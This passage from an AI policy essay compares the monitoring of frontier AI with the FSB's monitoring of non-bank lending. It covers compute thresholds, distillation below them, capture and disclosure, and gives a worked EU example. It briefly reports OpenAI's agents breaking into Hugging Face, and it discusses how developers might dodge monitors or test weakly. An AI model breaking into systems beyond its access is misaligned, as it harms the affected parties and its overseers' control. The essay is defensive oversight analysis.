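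The 2025 exercise also found a large gap in the data on private credit, which is lending that a company negotiates directly with one or a few non-bank lenders. Private credit has grown fast, but the participating authorities had no standard definition for reporting it. They could identify only about $0.5 trillion, against commercial estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Some authorities supplied no figures, so the official records may be better than the comparison suggests. Most private credit funds also fall outside the narrow measure, because investors can't withdraw their money quickly and the funds borrow little. The FSB designed the measure before these funds became important.

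So a system built to catch lending that moved outside the rules was slow to classify the next form of it. But the broad count and a special questionnaire still brought the problem to light, which a count of listed risks alone would not have done. An AI monitor could copy the two steps with its own functions:

| AI function | Who may perform it | Reasons to examine it closely |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a model's abilities | Developers, and companies that modify open models | High scores on dangerous skills |
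| Running models at scale | Developers and large users | Many agents working with little supervision |
| Supplying computing power | Chip sellers and cloud companies | Large customers with no clear purpose |
| Giving others access | Developers, resellers and hosting platforms | Capability close to that of a restricted model |

A company that trains from scratch, one that distils and one that adds reasoning training would all be in the first row. If a company switched between these techniques, the details within that row would change, but the company would still be counted.

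A monitoring body also needs data from outside the largest economies. The Cayman Islands accounted for 90.7% of the worldwide growth in hedge fund assets in 2024, so the FSB would have missed nearly all of that growth if it had surveyed only the largest economies. An AI count that left out Malaysia or Singapore might miss chips in the same way.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Financial monitors can use dollars to compare activity in bond funds and leasing companies, but AI has no equivalent unit. A FLOP of pre-training is not comparable to a FLOP of reinforcement learning, and neither measures danger. An AI monitor would need at least two totals, one for resources and one for tested capability, and they could move in opposite directions.

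The FSB also depends on statistics that governments took decades to build. It has no binding powers and needs few, because most of its participants' figures already exist. No country has national accounts for training compute or model use, so an international AI body without powers would probably collect little beyond what companies chose to publish.

The delay would be a more serious problem. The FSB published its figures for the end of 2024 on 16 December 2025. Over a similar delay, METR's time horizon would have grown about ninefold.

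Finally, lending outside banks becomes dangerous mainly when there is a lot of it or when large banks depend on it, so missing a small lender has little effect on the total or on anyone's safety. A single small company with a stolen or distilled model might be dangerous, though. A broad count can show an AI monitor where activity is going, but it is a poor way to find one dangerous model. The monitor needs tips, tests and records from suppliers to do that.

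### Trade secrets, antitrust, cost and capture

Companies object that a monitor would expose their secrets. NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audits and data-sharing in the House draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is fair, and it also applies to safety, since a leaked training method could help every developer go faster. The best response is for the monitor to request less data, such as compute bills, which don't reveal the algorithm.

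Publishing only totals protects companies less well in AI than in finance. If only two developers use a certain substitute and the monitor publishes a total of 80 units, the developer that used 50 knows that its rival used 30. With three developers, each learns only the sum of the other two, but that may still reveal a lot if one of those two is much larger than the other. Statistical offices commonly withhold totals with too few contributors, and an AI monitor would have to withhold many of its totals for the same reason. It could publish broad bands instead, or release exact figures after a year or two.

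Antitrust law is a problem when competitors share data with each other. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that under the US Sherman Act, courts treat a bare agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of other joint projects. A promise by several companies to slow down together could count as a bare agreement to limit output, while joint safety research carries less legal risk if each company still sets its own schedule. Existing protections for joint research cover only some of this cooperation.

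A public monitor avoids most of the difficulty, because each company reports to it separately and makes no agreements with its rivals. Holland & Knight makes the same point about embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the federal examiners who work inside large banks. The difficulty returns if the monitor shares companies' plans with their rivals, such as the size and date of next quarter's training runs, so it should publish only past activity.

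Companies sometimes need to share data directly, for example to link fraudulent accounts across several developers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange data on hacking threats without antitrust liability. A bipartisan bill would allow similar exchanges about distillation and other AI security threats, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). Narrow permission like this seems easier to defend than a general antitrust waiver. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a waiver because it would let a few rivals write the rules for everyone else.

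Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act address the worry about small firms by covering only developers with large AI research budgets. That keeps costs down, but some substitutes will appear at small firms. Giving the monitor the power to question firms that have no duty to report would solve most of this problem. Suppose the monitor sends 40 small companies a year a short questionnaire that takes 20 hours to answer, at $150 an hour. Each company would spend $3,000, for a total of $120,000. These figures are invented, but even five times that total would be small compared with the cost of training a capable model. Cloud companies could answer some of the questions instead.

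The hardest objection to answer is capture, in which a monitor comes to serve the companies it watches. Companies have most of the expertise and data, and they help write the laws. For example, Anthropic drafted a bill under which evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each large developer and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it puts the company's business interests first.

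Governments can capture a monitoring body too. América TeVé reports that a White House office recently asked staff of the US testing centre to report to it informally, and critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties might bring the centre more money and attention.

Several protections are fairly inexpensive. The monitor, not the company, should choose and pay the auditors, and it should move embedded staff to a different company every year or two. A law can fix the publication date and require the monitor to record every request that a company refused. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are roughly five leading US developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. That is probably right for the largest developers,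 provided the government pays for enough staff. Outside researchers should also keep their own estimates, so that someone can notice if the official figures start to look too reassuring.

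## Deciding what a signal justifies and publishing it

A monitoring body with good data will see odd signals every month, and most will have innocent explanations. Investigating them all would waste staff time and annoy honest companies, but waiting for certainty could mean acting too late. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes a similar dilemma for lawmakers, who can lock in rules that don't work if they move early and leave people unprotected if they delay. A monitor can ease the problem by requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome actions.

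### From signal to action

| Step | Evidence it needs | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the signal | A second source whose errors have a different cause | Record the signal and wait for more data |
| Ask the company | An itemised answer, with bills or logs behind it | Send a formal request |
| Classify the cause | Whether the rule applied, and dated plans showing why the company chose its method | Leave the motive open |
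| Size the effect | The number of similar models and how capable they are | Publish a wide range |
| Choose a response | The results of the earlier steps | Keep watching until a fixed date |

The monitor looks for a second source before questioning the company because the company's own answer is not independent, and a company with something to hide could use the warning to clean up its records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no compute-threshold regime has an independent technical way to check that a declared figure is accurate, so the monitor will usually have to rely on indirect evidence from bills, power use and test scores.

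There are four possible responses to a signal. Taking no action is right when a retest or the company's reply explains the signal. Closer watch means testing the company's next model and checking its next declaration, with an end date so that old files don't pile up. A formal inquiry requires a reason to think that a particular duty applied and the company didn't meet it, and a high test score alone isn't enough. Changing the rule requires evidence that it keeps missing capable models, or one miss serious enough to justify the change on its own, even if no one has done wrong.

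The authority should depart from this order when the danger is immediate. If a test suggests that an uncovered model can help build a weapon, the authority should use whatever emergency powers it has and work out the cause later.

### A model just under the line

In this invented example, a company releases a model in the EU on 1 July 2026 and tells the AI Office that training took 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 6% below the threshold of 10^25. The model scores 166 on a capability index, and the covered models released that summer score between 163 and 168. The capability screen set out earlier predicts a score of 157.8, so the model is 8.2 points above the line. Any gap above 6 points triggers a query.

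One score is not enough, because scores on the index have wide ranges. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If a score of 166 had the same margins, its range would start at about 163.5, only 5.7 points above the prediction.

To confirm the signal, the office reruns the tests with private questions and gets 165, a gap of 7.2 points. It also finds that a cloud company had announced a 75-day contract to supply the developer with 6,000 chips about as fast as the H100. At 35% of peak, those chips would do about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The declared figure implies that they ran at only 24% of peak or spent part of the time on other work. Both are possible, so the office has good reason to ask but no proof of a false declaration.

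**Asking.** The company sends an itemised total.

| Item | FLOP | In the declared figure? | Does the EU count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.1 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 2.6 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, samples used | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, samples discarded | 1.1 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| Reward models | 0.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
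| Evaluations and failed experiments | 1.9 × 10^24 | No | No |

Everything adds up to 1.3 × 10^25, which fits the cloud contract. But the company left out the discarded samples, which bring the legal total to 1.05 × 10^25, so it should have notified the office. The company might reply that its figure was within the 30% margin of error that the Commission accepts. The office would probably reject this, because the margin allows for imprecise measurement and the company omitted a whole category.

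**Classifying.** The company broke a rule that applied to it, intentionally or not. The breach barely affects the signal, because adding the discarded samples raises the expected score by only 0.3 points. The company also says its model learned from another developer's open model, which was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP that the EU doesn't count. Adding that compute is a crude correction, but it raises the expected score to 162.9 and cuts the gap to 2.1 points, which is within the usual scatter. Distillation therefore explains most of the high score, so the office found the breach partly by luck.

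To classify the distillation as avoidance, the office would need dated plans that set a ceiling of 10^25 and gave the legal duties as the reason. If the plans instead show that the company chose distillation a year earlier to save money, the office should record it as ordinary progress.

The displaced share means little for one model, so the office looks for others like it. Twelve covered models score at least 163. The office finds three more at that level that were distilled from larger models and are correctly classified as below the threshold. Once the company's model moves into scope, 3 of the 16 models at that level, or 19%, have no systemic-risk duties.

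The office opens a formal inquiry into the missing notification only. It monitors the other three models more closely and tests them for dangerous skills, because the Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute. It also proposes counting some teacher compute. This would require revising the Commission's guidelines, which is much easier than amending the Act.

Other replies would have justified different actions. If the company had reported a complete total of 9.4 × 10^24, the office would have had no breach to investigate and should only have kept watching. A refusal to answer would have justified a formal request backed by fines. If the plans had shown that the company trimmed the run to escape the duties, the trimming would still have been lawful, and the office could have used it as evidence for changing the rule but not for punishing the company.

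### Choosing a repair that fits the failure

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, broader bill, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, thinks the veto was a mistake. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law. A large company may gain from rules that burden smaller rivals more, so the state should judge the request by its content.

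California's law could miss this incident without anyone evading it, so an inquiry into evasion would have been the wrong response. A lower compute threshold might not have helped either, because the law defines an incident narrowly. Applying two jurisdictions' rules to the same incident is an easy way to find which condition was not met, and Herbosch thinks this one was reportable in the EU.

Most repairs to an AI rule bring substitutes of their own.

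| Repair | What it would catch | New substitute it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold | Efficient models, such as most of Anthropic's in 2026 | Still smaller runs, and more compute at the time of use |
| Tie the threshold to the largest run | A steady number of models as compute grows | Runs just below the set fraction |
| Lower the threshold on a schedule | Models that need less compute each year | Runs finished just before each cut |
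| Count more kinds of compute | Distilled and heavily post-trained models | Relabelled work, and data or methods bought from another company |
| Add a capability test | Strong general models, however developers trained them | Less testing, weak effort on tests, and narrow specialist models |
| Regulate large developers | All of a company's models, including internal ones | Work at small companies and contractors |

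**A lower or indexed threshold.** Lowering the threshold helps only for a limited time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The tenfold cut Anthropic proposes would offset about two years of progress at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest.

Proposals differ widely on how low to set compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that give numbers would prohibit training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s running at 35% of peak would reach in about three weeks. This would bring many university groups under a rule meant for the leading companies.

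Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that if governments raise a compute threshold to follow the frontier, smaller developers will soon reach the same capability below it, and that if governments hold it at 10^26 operations, cheaper computing will eventually bring in much of the industry. If the threshold were instead a fraction of the largest training run, one company's enormous run would raise it for everybody and could exempt a more efficient rival.

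**Counting more compute.** A broader count would deal with the distilled model in the worked case, but lawmakers would have to define every new category. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list some of the questions this raises in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. If a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated compute count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does ordinary use count as training? If a covered model discovers a better algorithm, is a small model built with that algorithm also covered? US states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be covered in one state but not in another.

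Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest how to write such a definition when companies may relabel their work. They would rather count some harmless activity than miss activity that speeds up AI, and they ignore anything that uses little compute. The most robust definition would count all of a company's work, but they accept a more complicated one so that companies can still use their remaining compute for safety research. That is sensible for a limit on compute. For a rule that only requires reports, counting all work is probably better, because reporting safety work doesn't stop anyone from doing it.

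*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The threshold therefore rises as the best systems improve. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 154 in November 2025 and 174 a year later, so in November 2026 the definition would cover systems scoring about 154 or more, however much compute they used.

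Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a capability trigger would reward developers for not looking for dangerous abilities if they run the tests themselves. They add that such abilities probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so the trigger may come too late for any duty that should apply before or during a run. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that a specialist system could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests. The authority would need its own tests, including some for particular dangers such as biological weapons.

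Pre-training loss would be a poor substitute for such tests. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If the first model's developer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.72. A limit on loss per token would stop the second model first, and a developer could avoid reaching it by using longer tokens. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference.

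### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rule to large developers, regardless of the size of their models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration.

Their case is partly practical, since companies change more slowly than models do and a legislator can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods. They compare AI with banking and insurance, where regulators often supervise the firm because products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a company's later actions rarely make a medicine it has already shipped riskier.

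They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method badly and lose it to a foreign government. Hundreds of small models working together might do what one large model can, although each took little compute to train. A strong agent with no knowledge of biological weapons could work with a weaker model that has this knowledge. A rule that applies to one model at a time would miss all of these.

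The approach fits Anthropic's position well, because a company that spends billions stays covered even if it trains every model efficiently, but it works badly for small developers. Thomson Reuters' project cost about $40 million, or 4% of the sample trigger, and a company that distils a dangerous model might spend less. The rule must also define which spending counts. The sample text covers work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building broadly capable models, so a company could try to describe some of its research as ordinary product development, though the monitor would at least have its accounts to check.

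Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the July draft of the FRONTIER Act, in which the full licensing scheme applied only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. SB 53 could also move toward company-based rules, with a smaller change. It already singles out developers that have trained a model above its threshold, so the legislature could require them to report incidents involving any of their models. That would not cover a company whose models all stayed below the threshold.

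### Keeping compute as a first filter

Transformer's 2024 essay proposes testing every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities and basing restrictions only on the results. A developer knows how much compute it used before it has a product, but learns the number of users only after release. Without a threshold, the authority would have to test every model. At a hypothetical $50,000 per model, testing the 80,000 modified Llama models listed on Hugging Face in early 2025 would cost $4 billion, while testing 100 models above a threshold would cost $5 million.

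Part of the original case for compute thresholds is out of date. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) called compute-based rules a light burden because only a few companies could do frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. That argument is weaker for the EU's threshold if more than 100 models exceed it by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast. The Transformer essay also assumed that the most capable models would be those with the most training compute, but this does not hold for Anthropic's 2026 models. A compute threshold can still work as a filter if it is low enough and exceeding it imposes little burden. Ansari, who criticises compute thresholds for ignoring inference, still considers them a useful pre-screen.

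*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus among researchers on whether to use compute thresholds, and raises the possibility of combining compute with test results. A reasonable combination would use a low compute threshold to require only notification and access for testing. Poor results on safety tests, or strong results on dangerous skills, would trigger heavier duties. Large developers, identified by their spending, would have duties covering all their work, including internal models. These duties would still apply if a developer used distillation to keep a model below the compute threshold, and test results could still bring a small developer under the heavier duties.

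A small company could still have a dangerous model that falls below the threshold and that nobody has tested. The authority could set aside part of its testing budget for models below the threshold, choosing some based on their scores or a tip and others at random.

### What to publish and what to hold back

A monitor should publish its totals, ranges, methods and revisions, along with how many signals it received, how many a second source confirmed, and what it did about them. In the worked case, it could report one confirmed counting error, three capable models outside the rule and a proposal to count teacher compute for the year. It should not name the company before a formal finding, since publicity at the closer-watch stage could damage an honest business.

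When a monitor changes how it calculates an index, it should publish the old and new figures side by side for at least a year. Otherwise, readers may mistake a new formula for a change in AI, or suspect that officials chose the formula to improve the figures. Epoch AI, for example, has changed its capability index to a Bayesian statistical model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets researchers compare models directly.

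The monitor should not publish the size of the smallest cluster it can find, the exact score gap that prompts a query, or which suppliers don't send it data, because these details would mainly help people who want to avoid detection. The legal threshold has to be public so that companies know their duties, but they don't need to know the detection limit to obey the law.

A weak monitor could use secrecy to hide how little it finds. METR's work at Anthropic shows how secrecy affects readers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its progress, so outsiders could read the conclusion on that point but not check it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, METR tries to mark each place where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence.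 A public monitor should do the same, and should say who asked for each redaction and whether it affects the result.

Independent reviewers could see the detection limits in confidence and publish their assessment of them. They could also test the monitor. Suppose they slip 20 false declarations into its files and the monitor finds 13. It could publish a detection rate of 65%, with a 95% range of about 43 to 82%, without revealing which kinds of case it missed. The public would learn that the monitor misses many cases, without developers learning much about how to avoid detection.

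Random inspections reduce the need for secrecy. If staying below a detection limit guaranteed that a company would not be inspected, knowing the limit would greatly help a company hiding a run. It helps less if the monitor also inspects some companies at random, so the monitor can be more open about its methods. The monitor can also publish old limits after replacing the equipment or data behind them, so that researchers can eventually judge how well the earlier estimates were made.
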